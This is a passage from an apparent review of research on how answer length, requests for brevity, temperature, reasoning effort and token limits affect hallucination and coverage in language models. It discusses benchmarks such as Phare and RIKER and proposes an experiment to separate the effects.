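Comparisons between models usually provide little evidence about the effect of length, because the models also differ in ability. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers were more likely to meet all the requirements of a question (a rank correlation of about 0.7), which the paper attributes to more capable models writing more. However, GPT-5.5 had the second-best result with one of the shortest average answers (about 990 words, compared with about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. On European data protection law, a system based on GPT-5 made the most claims per answer (17.9 on average) but had the lowest answer-level hallucination rate, at 20.1%, compared with a high of 48.3% for a system based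 on Llama-3-8B.

*AgenticFinBench* allows a closer comparison because it ran the same model in several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 230 financial questions. A claim counts as hallucinated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it and outside evidence contradicts it.

| Harness | Claims per answer | Unconfirmed claims | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucinated claim |
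|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 41.6 | 2.69% | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| Codex CLI | 70.3 | 2.24% | 0.26% | 13.0% |
| DSH | 81.9 | 6.59% | 0.61% | 31.3% |
| Pi | 126.8 | 1.98% | 0.62% | 41.7% |

With Pi, the model made three times as many claims as with WorkBuddy, but smaller shares of them were unconfirmed or hallucinated. The answers with Pi were still more likely to contain at least one hallucinated claim, because each contained so many more claims. The middle rows show no steady trend with length.

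These agents could search for information while they worked, and with Pi, the retrieved material supported 96.5% of the claims. If precision falls in GPT-4o's biographies because the model runs out of facts it remembers well, an agent that can look up more facts should write at length without the same decline. The results are consistent with this explanation, though the harnesses also differ in other ways.

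Differences between systems can also be much larger than any effect of length. Three configurations each made about 49 claims per answer, but their share of hallucinated claims was 0.06% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Pi, 0.40% for Claude Opus 5.5 with Codex CLI, and 2.13% for Seed-2.1-pro with Trae Work.

The share of unconfirmed claims also depends on the question. Kimi K3's answers averaged 73 claims, and 4.25% of its claims were unconfirmed. If the unconfirmed claims were spread at random over answers of that length, about 96% of the answers would contain at least one, but only 61% did. A tenth of the questions accounted for 62% of the unconfirmed claims. Kimi K3's rate was steady across short and long answers, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length, because nobody assigned the lengths. Good sources may have been easier to find for the questions that led to long answers, which could have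 hidden a decline in accuracy.

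## Whether asking for short answers increases fabrication

*Phare* (2025), by Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found that instructions to be brief made many models more likely to repeat false information. This widely reported result contrasts with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that a slightly larger share of GPT-4o's claims was unsupported when they asked it for longer biographies.

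### Questions based on satirical news

The test consists of 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. A language model wrote the questions from satirical material, such as articles in *The Onion*, and people reviewed them. Of the prompts, 430 gave the model neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or none at all. The other 446 asked for brevity, in wording that ranged from "in a concise manner" to "in a few words". Seventeen models answered the prompts, and three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged the answers by majority vote.

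One question asked which country planned to deploy elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No such plan existed, but one model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called "Colère". A model passes this kind of question if it rejects the premise or says that it isn't aware of the event. Other questions have no false premise, and a model fails only if it repeats a satirical claim, such as that yoga is the second most common cause of death in the United States. Any other answer passes, even a wrong one. The pass rate therefore measures how often models avoid particular falsehoods, and an answer can pass despite containing other fabrications.

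Instructions to be concise significantly lowered the pass rate for 11 of the 17 models. The table groups the models by p-value, adjusted for running 17 tests. A smaller p-value means the difference is harder to explain by chance.

| Adjusted p-value | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 0.0001 to 0.0004 | Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 2 |
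| 0.002 to 0.015 | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 (0324 version) |
| 0.15 to 0.82 (not significant) | DeepSeek V3 (original), Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

The largest drop reported in the paper is 20%. This appears to mean percentage points, because PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* gives figures from Giskard's chart in which Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 84% of the time with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones. For GPT-4o, Creative Collaboration's *More concise chatbot responses tied to increase in hallucinations, study finds* (2025) reports a drop from 74% to 63%. With about 440 prompts per condition, an 11-point drop should give a smaller p-value than the paper's 0.008, so the chart and the paper may use slightly different data.

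A non-significant result doesn't show that brevity had no effect. With this many prompts, the margin of error on each difference is about six percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a drop of three or four.

To check whether the judges favored longer answers, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 judgments from each condition by hand and found three errors in each set. A sample of that size could miss a small bias, but probably not one large enough to explain a 20-point drop.

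The benchmark also includes 679 factual questions based on news and Wikipedia articles, but the paper reports the effect of concise instructions only for the satirical material. It therefore doesn't show that short answers to ordinary questions are less accurate.

The pass rate and the false acceptance rate for nonexistent subjects are both measured per answer, not per claim. Asking for short answers could therefore increase the share of answers that contain a fabrication while reducing the total number of fabricated claims.

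### Does a correction need more room?

Giskard's explanation is that an effective rebuttal usually takes more words than a direct answer. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) writes that models told to be concise must either fabricate a short answer or reject the question and risk looking unhelpful.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The paper reports how many tokens the models generated in total, which works out at about 100 per answer, but not how long the answers were under each type of instruction. It also doesn't compare the four concise wordings, although "in a few words" leaves less room than "in a concise manner". Even a four-word rebuttal, such as "No such plan exists", would have passed.

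A request for brevity may also change what the model treats as its task. A question that begins "Which country" and asks for a few words seems to call for the name of a country. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) provides some support for this idea, finding that routine task requests containing false claims suppress corrections even when the model knows the facts. If concise instructions have the same effect, inviting the model to point out false assumptions should help without allowing it more words.

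A general tendency to agree with the user is a less likely explanation. In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues varied how confidently the user stated false or controversial claims. Tone had no significant effect on the three Claude models, Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 4 Maverick, but all five did significantly worse on the satirical questions when told to be concise. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 3 27B and the original DeepSeek V3 showed the opposite pattern.

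The same instruction can also shorten some models' answers much more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), asking for brief answers to standard benchmark questions reduced the median answer length by 60% for large models, from 197 to 78 tokens, but by only 15% for small models. Some of the six models without a significant drop may therefore have kept their pass rates because they hardly shortened their answers.

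Giskard has since tested newer models, including some that reason before they answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, or from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that the user stated outright, but no better at resisting subtle false premises. The post doesn't compare neutral and concise instructions, so it doesn't show whether brevity affects these models the same way. Reasoning models would be useful for testing Giskard's explanation, because they can work out a rebuttal at length before writing a short answer.

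### What else an instruction can remove

Restricting the form of an answer can remove useful content even when there is nothing to correct. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 40 prompts, such as "How does encryption work to keep data secure?", with and without restrictions on style. Six restrictions each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". Two more banned commas together with either colons or lists. None of the eight asked for a shorter answer, but the answers became much shorter. GPT-4o-mini's average length fell from 472 words to 216.

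For three small open models and eight of the prompts, GPT-4o listed the claims in each unrestricted answer and checked which ones the restricted answer still conveyed.

| Model | Claims kept | Length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.9% |
| All three | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| All three, ban on lists only | 58% | 89% |

Overall, claims and length fell by about the same proportion, but not under every restriction. When the prompt banned commas, Qwen's answers kept only 10.5% of their original length but 33.9% of their claims. When it banned lists, Mistral's answers became slightly longer (105.5% of their original length) but kept only 59.2% of their claims.

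The Mistral result suggests that the restrictions didn't cause all of the measured loss. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so even two unrestricted answers to the same prompt would probably make somewhat different claims. New claims in the restricted answer also earned no credit. Comparing pairs of unrestricted answers would have shown how much of the 50% loss was ordinary variation. The restrictions certainly caused some of it, since human evaluators rated the restricted answers 17% to 47% less comprehensive, depending on the model.

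The measured effect also depends on whether the evaluator scores the answers separately or together. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the restrictions appeared to lower quality by an average of 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers directly, it rated the restricted ones 23.4% less comprehensive. An answer that leaves out half the content can still score well if the evaluator has no fuller answer to compare it with.

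Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not measure fabrication. Human evaluators rated the restricted answers 6% to 22% lower for correctness, but they rated each pair of answers side by side, so the lower ratings could partly reflect missing information.

The models could often write full answers under the restrictions. In a smaller test with ten prompts, they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without the word "the". Llama's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to follow the restriction from the start. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. Drafting a full answer and then condensing it might also preserve corrections, but this experiment had no false premises to correct.

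An instruction that appears to be only about pleasantries can have a similar effect. When the researchers told Qwen-2.5-7B to leave out opening remarks such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 on average.

### How much of an answer is surplus

Asking for short answers removes some text that the answers don't need. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) looked for text that models could leave out to save energy. They gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets, most of them factual, and sorted the text of 500 answers into six categories.

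| Content | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer to the question | about 42% |
| Additional helpful information | about 21% |
| Irrelevant text | about 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | about 11.5% |
| Conversational phrases | about 5.2% |
| Repetition of earlier content | the remaining 2% or so |

The irrelevant text, including hallucinated and endlessly repeated material, was especially common in the Phi-3 and Llama 3 models. Newer models may produce less of it. The researchers sorted text by its purpose, not its accuracy, so text they classed as a minimal answer can still be wrong.

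They then added instructions to the prompts. "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened the answers by about 60% on average, and "Answer briefly" by about 38%. Both instructions generally raised ROUGE-L F1. Precision rose substantially and recall fell slightly, as expected with reference answers that averaged 4 to 68 tokens, depending on the dataset.

The study did not check whether the shorter answers were true. In one of its examples, Gemma-2-9B, when told to answer briefly, began its directions for connecting an iPhone to a television by saying to enable Miracast, which iPhones don't support. When given the minimal prompt, it correctly named AirPlay.

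Poddar and colleagues also found that Gemma sometimes left out explanations and additional information when asked to omit conversational phrases. Something similar happened when Qwen had to leave out its opening remarks, which shows how hard it can be to remove only unnecessary text.

### Why both findings can be true

The results on satirical questions are compatible with longer biographies being less accurate, because shorter answers leave out different things in the two tasks. A biography can omit a doubtful date or an obscure award and still be true. But when a question has a false premise, an answer that omits the correction may be false.

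A rough calculation shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose neutral instructions produce answers with ten claims and concise instructions produce answers with two. For questions with true premises, assume that 9.5% of the claims in the long answers and 5.5% in the short ones are fabricated, which are the shares of unsupported claims in GPT-4o's longest and shortest biographies. For questions with false premises, assume that answers fail at Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates of 16% under neutral instructions and 36% under concise ones, and that every claim in a failed answer is fabricated and none in a passed answer is.

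| Premise and measure | Ten-claim answers | Two-claim answers |
|---|---|---|
| True: share of claims fabricated | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| True: fabricated claims per 100 answers | 95 | 11 |
| False: share of claims fabricated | 16% | 36% |
| False: fabricated claims per 100 answers | 160 | 72 |

Concise instructions reduce the number of fabricated claims whether a question's premise is true or false. But they raise the share of claims that are fabricated by 20 percentage points when the premise is false, and lower it by only 4 when the premise is true. If more than one in six questions had a false premise, the average share across all answers would rise. These figures come from different models and tests, so the threshold is only an illustration. A company that expects few false premises could still have good reason to ask for short answers, but one that runs a rumor-checking service should be more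 cautious.

### An experiment to separate the effects

Researchers could test this account directly by asking the same models questions with true and false premises under several length limits. Each question would have two nearly identical versions, such as "What did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize for?" and the same question about a third prize, which she never won. Researchers could cap answers at 10, 50 and 200 words, request a rewrite of any answer that exceeds the cap, and include a condition with no limit.

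Half the prompts would also invite the model to point out any false assumption in the question. Two premises, four length conditions and two versions of the instructions give 16 combinations. The researchers would score length, coverage and fabrication for each combination, and report fabricated claims both as a number and as a share of all claims.

For the second prize, full coverage could require the field, the year and the discovery of polonium and radium. For the supposed third prize, the main required fact is that Curie won only two. An answer like "I'm not aware of a third prize" avoids fabrication but doesn't give that fact, so it should get a lower coverage score than a full correction. The Phare test would pass both answers.

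The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Corrections need room | With false premises, corrections become more common as the limit rises, and the invitation helps little at 10 words |
| A request for brevity narrows the task | With false premises, the invitation makes corrections much more common even at 10 words |
| Longer answers add riskier details | With true premises, the fabricated share of claims rises with the limit |

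More than one of these could be true. It would confirm that the two findings are compatible if the fabricated share rises with the length limit for questions with true premises and falls for questions with false ones.

The researchers should also ask each model separately whether Curie won a third Nobel Prize. A model that gets this wrong lacks the knowledge to correct the premise, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about the effect of brevity. People should check a sample of the automatic scores from every cell, because automatic judges may make different mistakes on short and long answers.

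If the correction rate fell from 80% to 70%, a study would need about 290 questions per cell for an 80% chance of a significant result, and about 1,100 if the rate fell only to 75%. Using the same questions in every cell should reduce these numbers, because the cells would no longer differ in question difficulty.

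## How temperature and other generation settings change each measure

A developer can also alter a model's answers without changing the prompt, by adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. The most common advice for factual work is to set the temperature to zero.

A temperature of zero makes answers more repeatable, but *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that it can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right year a probability of 0.6 and a wrong year 0.4. It will always be right at a temperature of zero and right 60% of the time at 1. On a question where these probabilities are reversed, it will always be wrong at zero and right 40% of the time at 1.

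### Finding facts and inventing them

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested the advice on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test method, RIKER, comes from Roig's company, Kamiwaza AI. It uses templates to turn a database of made-up entities and facts into documents. The questions come from the same database, so the right answers are known in advance. No language model writes the documents or grades the answers.

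There are three kinds of question:

- Some have their answer in a single document. The share a model gets right measures how well it finds facts.
- Some require combining several documents, for example to count or add things up.
- Some ask about entities that appear in no document, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these that a model gets wrong, typically by giving a specific answer when there is none.

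All 35 models answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each temperature. Every model worked with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also worked with 128,000 tokens, and 11 also worked with 200,000.

Models that were equally good at finding facts could differ greatly in how often they invented them. The table shows results at 32,000 tokens, using each model's best temperature for each measure.

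| Model | Facts found | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72% | 1.19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73% | 28.08% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B would score about the same on a test with only answerable questions. The difference between them matters more when users ask more questions that the documents don't answer. If 5 of every 100 questions have no answer in the documents, GLM 4.5 Air would make about 8 errors and Llama about 12. If 50 of every 100 have no answer, GLM would make about 6 and Llama about 30.

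Models usually fabricated more when given longer documents. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate was 7.04% at 32,000 tokens, 13.75% at 128,000 and 69.53% at 200,000. No model got below 10% at 200,000 tokens. A few weak models fabricated less with more text, but they also became less accurate overall. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, while its overall accuracy fell from 54% to 44%. A low fabrication rate is therefore only reassuring if the model still answers the questions that have answers.

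### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

Roig counted how often each temperature came out best across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The last row is calculated by assuming that temperature makes no difference.

| Measure | Zero was best | A higher setting was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining several documents | 51 | 39 |
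| Least fabrication | 42 | 48 |
| Expected by chance | 22.5 | 67.5 |

Roig concludes from the fabrication row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The count doesn't support this, because it compares one setting with the best of three. If temperature had no effect and chance affected all four settings equally, one of the higher settings would win about 75% of the time. They won only 53% of the time. Temperature zero came first in 42 combinations, while the other three settings averaged 16 wins each. With the same correction, zero's 54 wins on overall accuracy look stronger than the paper suggests.

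This doesn't prove that a temperature of zero minimizes fabrication, because the chance figure is only a rough guide. Eight runs at zero are nearly identical, so averaging them may reduce random error less than averaging eight varied runs at 1.0. If that made zero's scores much noisier than the others, zero could rank first up to half of the time even if temperature had no effect. Zero would also rank first about half of the time if raising the temperature steadily reduced fabrication in half of the models and increased it in the other half. The 90 combinations also include the same models several times, so they aren't independent. Comparing zero with each of the other temperatures separately, model by model, would be a better test.

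The settings that gave the highest accuracy usually also kept fabrication close to its lowest rate. For each model at 32,000 tokens, Roig's tables show the fabrication rate at the temperature and hardware that gave the highest accuracy, and the lowest fabrication rate at any combination of temperature and hardware. The median difference between these rates is only 0.2 percentage points. They are identical for 14 of the 35 models, and the largest difference is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

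Some of these differences are probably noise. At a temperature of zero, Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63% on two servers with the same hardware. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose steadily with temperature on one platform, from 6.35% at zero to 8.43%, but on another platform it was 14.38% at three of the four temperatures. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the discrepancy, which would mean that the software mattered more than the temperature.

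Temperature had a similarly modest effect on overall accuracy. The median accuracy gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about two points at 32,000 tokens. Roig later describes this gap as the advantage of temperature zero over other settings, but it compares each model's best and worst settings, whichever they were. A few gaps were larger, especially on questions that required combining documents, where GLM 4.6's scores at 128,000 tokens varied by almost 12 points.

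### Answers that never end

Roig's clearest evidence against a temperature of zero is its effect on output length: with long documents, some models got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit, most often at zero.

| Model and document length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
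| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of the ten cases that Roig lists, repetition loops become steadily less common as temperature rises from zero to 1.0. The likely reason is that at zero, nothing breaks the loop once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation. At a higher temperature, the model will sooner or later pick a different word. At 32,000 tokens, loops were rare at any temperature.

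Even a small share of endless answers can distort the average length. Suppose a typical answer has 100 tokens and the limit is 4,000. With GLM 4.7's rates of endless answers, the average would be about 201 tokens at temperature zero and 102 at temperature 1.0, although the typical answer would be the same length. Anyone comparing lengths across temperatures should also report the median and the share of answers that hit the limit.

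Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise for many business uses. That makes sense for long documents and a model prone to loops, but less so for short documents, where loops are rare and zero is more often the most accurate setting.

### Where accuracy fell as temperature rose

Two other studies found much clearer harm from high temperatures, but their designs made a decline more likely or easier to see.

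In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) asked five models short factual questions without giving them any documents. For each model and each of three datasets, they kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell in all five models. The two Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B held up better.

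Because the researchers kept only questions that each model got right at temperature zero, accuracy started at 100% and could not rise. Across the two questions about years, accuracy is 50% at zero (one right, one wrong) and still 50% at temperature 1 (the average of 60% and 40%). If a study kept only the first question, its measured accuracy would fall from 100% to 60%. The experiment shows how easily a model loses a correct answer, but not whether temperature zero gives more correct answers overall.

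The wide range of temperatures also matters, because error rates rise quickly above 1. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01 at each step. It then gets at least one token wrong about 5% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the wrong token's probability rises to about 0.09 at each step, and the chance of at least one error rises to about 38%. This may partly explain why numbers in the study stayed correct at high temperatures more often than people's names did. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names are more fragile because they take more tokens to write.

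They also propose a score for how firmly a model holds a fact:

f = (1 − H)^d × (t + 1) − H ÷ (t + 1)

Here H measures how uncertain the model was when it gave the right answer at temperature zero, from 0 (certain) to 1. The breaking temperature, t, is the lowest one at which the model gives the right answer in fewer than half of its ten attempts, and d sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. The final score is (f + 1) ÷ (f + 2), which puts f on a scale from 0 to 1. With d at 1, the average scores ranged from 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B. The 0.76 is less impressive than it looks, because an answer given with complete certainty that breaks at 0.2, the lowest temperature tested, would still score 0.69.

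The second study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translate 30 news articles from English into French and back. After each round, the researchers used FActScore to check the new English version against the original. At a temperature just above zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. At 1.0, it kept falling, and faster than at any lower setting.

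Repeated translation makes small losses visible. If each round lost 1% of the remaining facts, a single translation would look almost perfect, but only 37% of the facts would be left after 100 rounds. At temperatures near zero, the model can reach a version that translates back into itself, after which nothing changes. At higher temperatures, every round can introduce new changes. The result is relevant to systems in which models keep reprocessing their own text, but it doesn't show that a single translation at temperature 1.0 is much less accurate than one near zero.

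### Where temperature made little difference

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about Wikipedia excerpts and about versions of those excerpts that replaced the real names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones. The table shows accuracy for the two models they tested at several temperatures.

| Model and documents | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, real | 69.67% | 69.42% | 68.81% |
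| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, fictitious | 66.48% | 66.02% | 65.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real | 91.67% | 91.61% | 91.00% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fictitious | 88.78% | 88.69% | 88.06% |

Accuracy fell every time temperature was raised from zero to 1.0, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The margin of error on each figure is larger than that, so the decline may not be real. If it is, it is too small to matter for most purposes.

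Temperature didn't change factual precision in longer answers much either. In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) had four models answer biomedical questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, then split the answers into claims and checked each one. They report no consistent trend in the text, but in the chart caption they describe a slight decline and put the best settings between 0.1 and 0.3. The models are now old, and they were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

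There is less evidence about coverage, but it points the same way. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, using four recent open models and holding everything else constant. The share of questions with complete recall changed by no more than 0.46 percentage points for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Similarity scores were mostly stable too. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) used two of them to estimate how closely answers followed a supplied text. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, most models' scores changed by no more than about 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Developers who rely on an older or smaller model have more reason to test several temperatures.

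*Grounded Optimization* (2026) does not clearly show whether temperature affects errors, because its totals imply only 25 documents per setting. GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and a program counted errors such as content that didn't belong in the document. Without safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 errors per document at temperature 0 to 1.80 at 1.0, but the number of errors varied so much between documents that this difference could easily be chance. With safeguards, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24, or from three errors in total to six.

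### Prompt detail in summaries judged by people

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared the effects of temperature and prompt wording in the same experiment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarized 120 documents, and people compared these summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often the human summary won on each quality, averaged over the five models, so a higher number is worse for the models.

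| Prompt and temperature | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Detailed, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Detailed, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| One sentence, 0 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Detailed, with reasoning steps, 0 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Detailed, with self-correction, 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

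Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed none of the four figures by more than 0.01. Replacing the detailed prompt with a single sentence changed all of them by 0.04 to 0.08, always to the models' disadvantage. On faithfulness, the models' share of wins fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

The wording of the detailed prompts probably explains the difference. There were five, one for each dataset, and four of them told the model not to add information that wasn't in the source. The one-sentence prompt had no such instruction. The detailed prompts also included quality criteria and a format, so the experiment can't show which part helped. With 120 documents, chance could also account for some of the difference.

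The last two rows are for reasoning steps and self-correction. With reasoning steps, the model first listed the document's most important claims and the evidence for them. With self-correction, it looked for errors and omissions in its draft and then revised it. Both made the models more competitive on faithfulness and informativeness but less competitive on conciseness. Scoring faithfulness alone would favor self-correction, even though it had the worst conciseness result of the six conditions.

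Mohamed and colleagues also compared three translation prompts, the strictest of which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. With stricter prompts, the model preserved more of the facts over repeated translations and kept the wording closer to the original.

### Reasoning effort

Some providers let developers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, but more reasoning doesn't always produce better answers. Tighidet and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at all three of its reasoning effort levels.

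| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, real documents | Accuracy, fictitious documents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% |

Medium reasoning effort was the most accurate setting for both kinds of document, and the differences from low and high effort were statistically significant. Going from low to medium removed more than a third of the errors on real documents, a much larger effect than temperature had on the other two models in the study. A third of the questions asked for information that the document didn't contain, so accuracy partly reflects how well the model avoided fabrication. But the effort results combine all the questions, so it isn't clear whether more reasoning helped the model find facts, avoid inventing them, or both.

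When a model has no document to consult, additional reasoning may not help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it increased hallucinations in that model and GPT-5-mini.

Gemini's accuracy and hallucinations can both rise if the model attempts more questions. For example, a model might get 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and decline the other 50. If more reasoning leads it to attempt 20 of those 50 and it gets half of them right, it will have 40 right and 30 wrong. Its accuracy score would rise from 30% to 40% without showing the 10 additional wrong answers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may use additional reasoning better.

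Neither study reports how effort changes the length of the visible answer. Borisov and colleagues found that reasoning had no consistent effect on verbosity in their tests.

### Token limits and verbosity settings

An output token limit has the most direct effect on length, but experimenters usually use only one value. Fastowski and colleagues allowed 5 tokens, Seo and colleagues 256, the summarization study 1,024, and Mohamed and colleagues 8,000. None compared different limits, so their results don't show how a limit changes coverage or fabrication.

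The biomedical study shows how a 256-token limit can affect a comparison between models. The 12 open models' answers averaged between 1,014 and 1,166 characters, although the largest model had well over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. This is roughly the length of 256 tokens of English, so most answers probably ran until they hit the limit. GPT-4o's answers averaged 2,321 characters, which is too long for 256 tokens of ordinary English, so the limit apparently didn't apply to it in the same way. GPT-4o had the highest factual precision, but its answers were also about twice as long as the other models' answers.

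Seo and colleagues deleted any sentence that the limit had cut off, so that half a claim wouldn't count as an error. This is reasonable when measuring precision, but it hides what the reader loses. In one of their examples, the question was how often a type of cyst occurs in newborns and where on the body. The model began describing a review of hospital births and reached the limit before giving either answer. The remaining sentences could still be scored for precision, but the coverage score would be zero.

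If a length limit cuts the invented answer B from 200 words to 60, and its 20 claims are evenly spread, about 6 claims remain, of which 1.2 are fabricated. Factual precision stays at 0.8, and coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.24. If all four fabrications come after the cut, precision rises to 1.0 instead. A limit can therefore make an answer look more accurate by removing an ending that contains more fabrications. Answer A covers half of the required facts in the same 60 words because it is written to be short, whereas a limit doesn't move the important facts to the front of an answer.

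A verbosity setting, such as the one in Microsoft's documentation, should avoid this problem because the model can plan a shorter answer. None of these experiments varied such a setting. The results for prompts that ask for brevity suggest checking whether a low setting removes padding or required facts, and whether the model still corrects a false premise. Developers who use the setting can run the same questions at each level, including some about things that don't exist, and count the facts covered and the claims fabricated.
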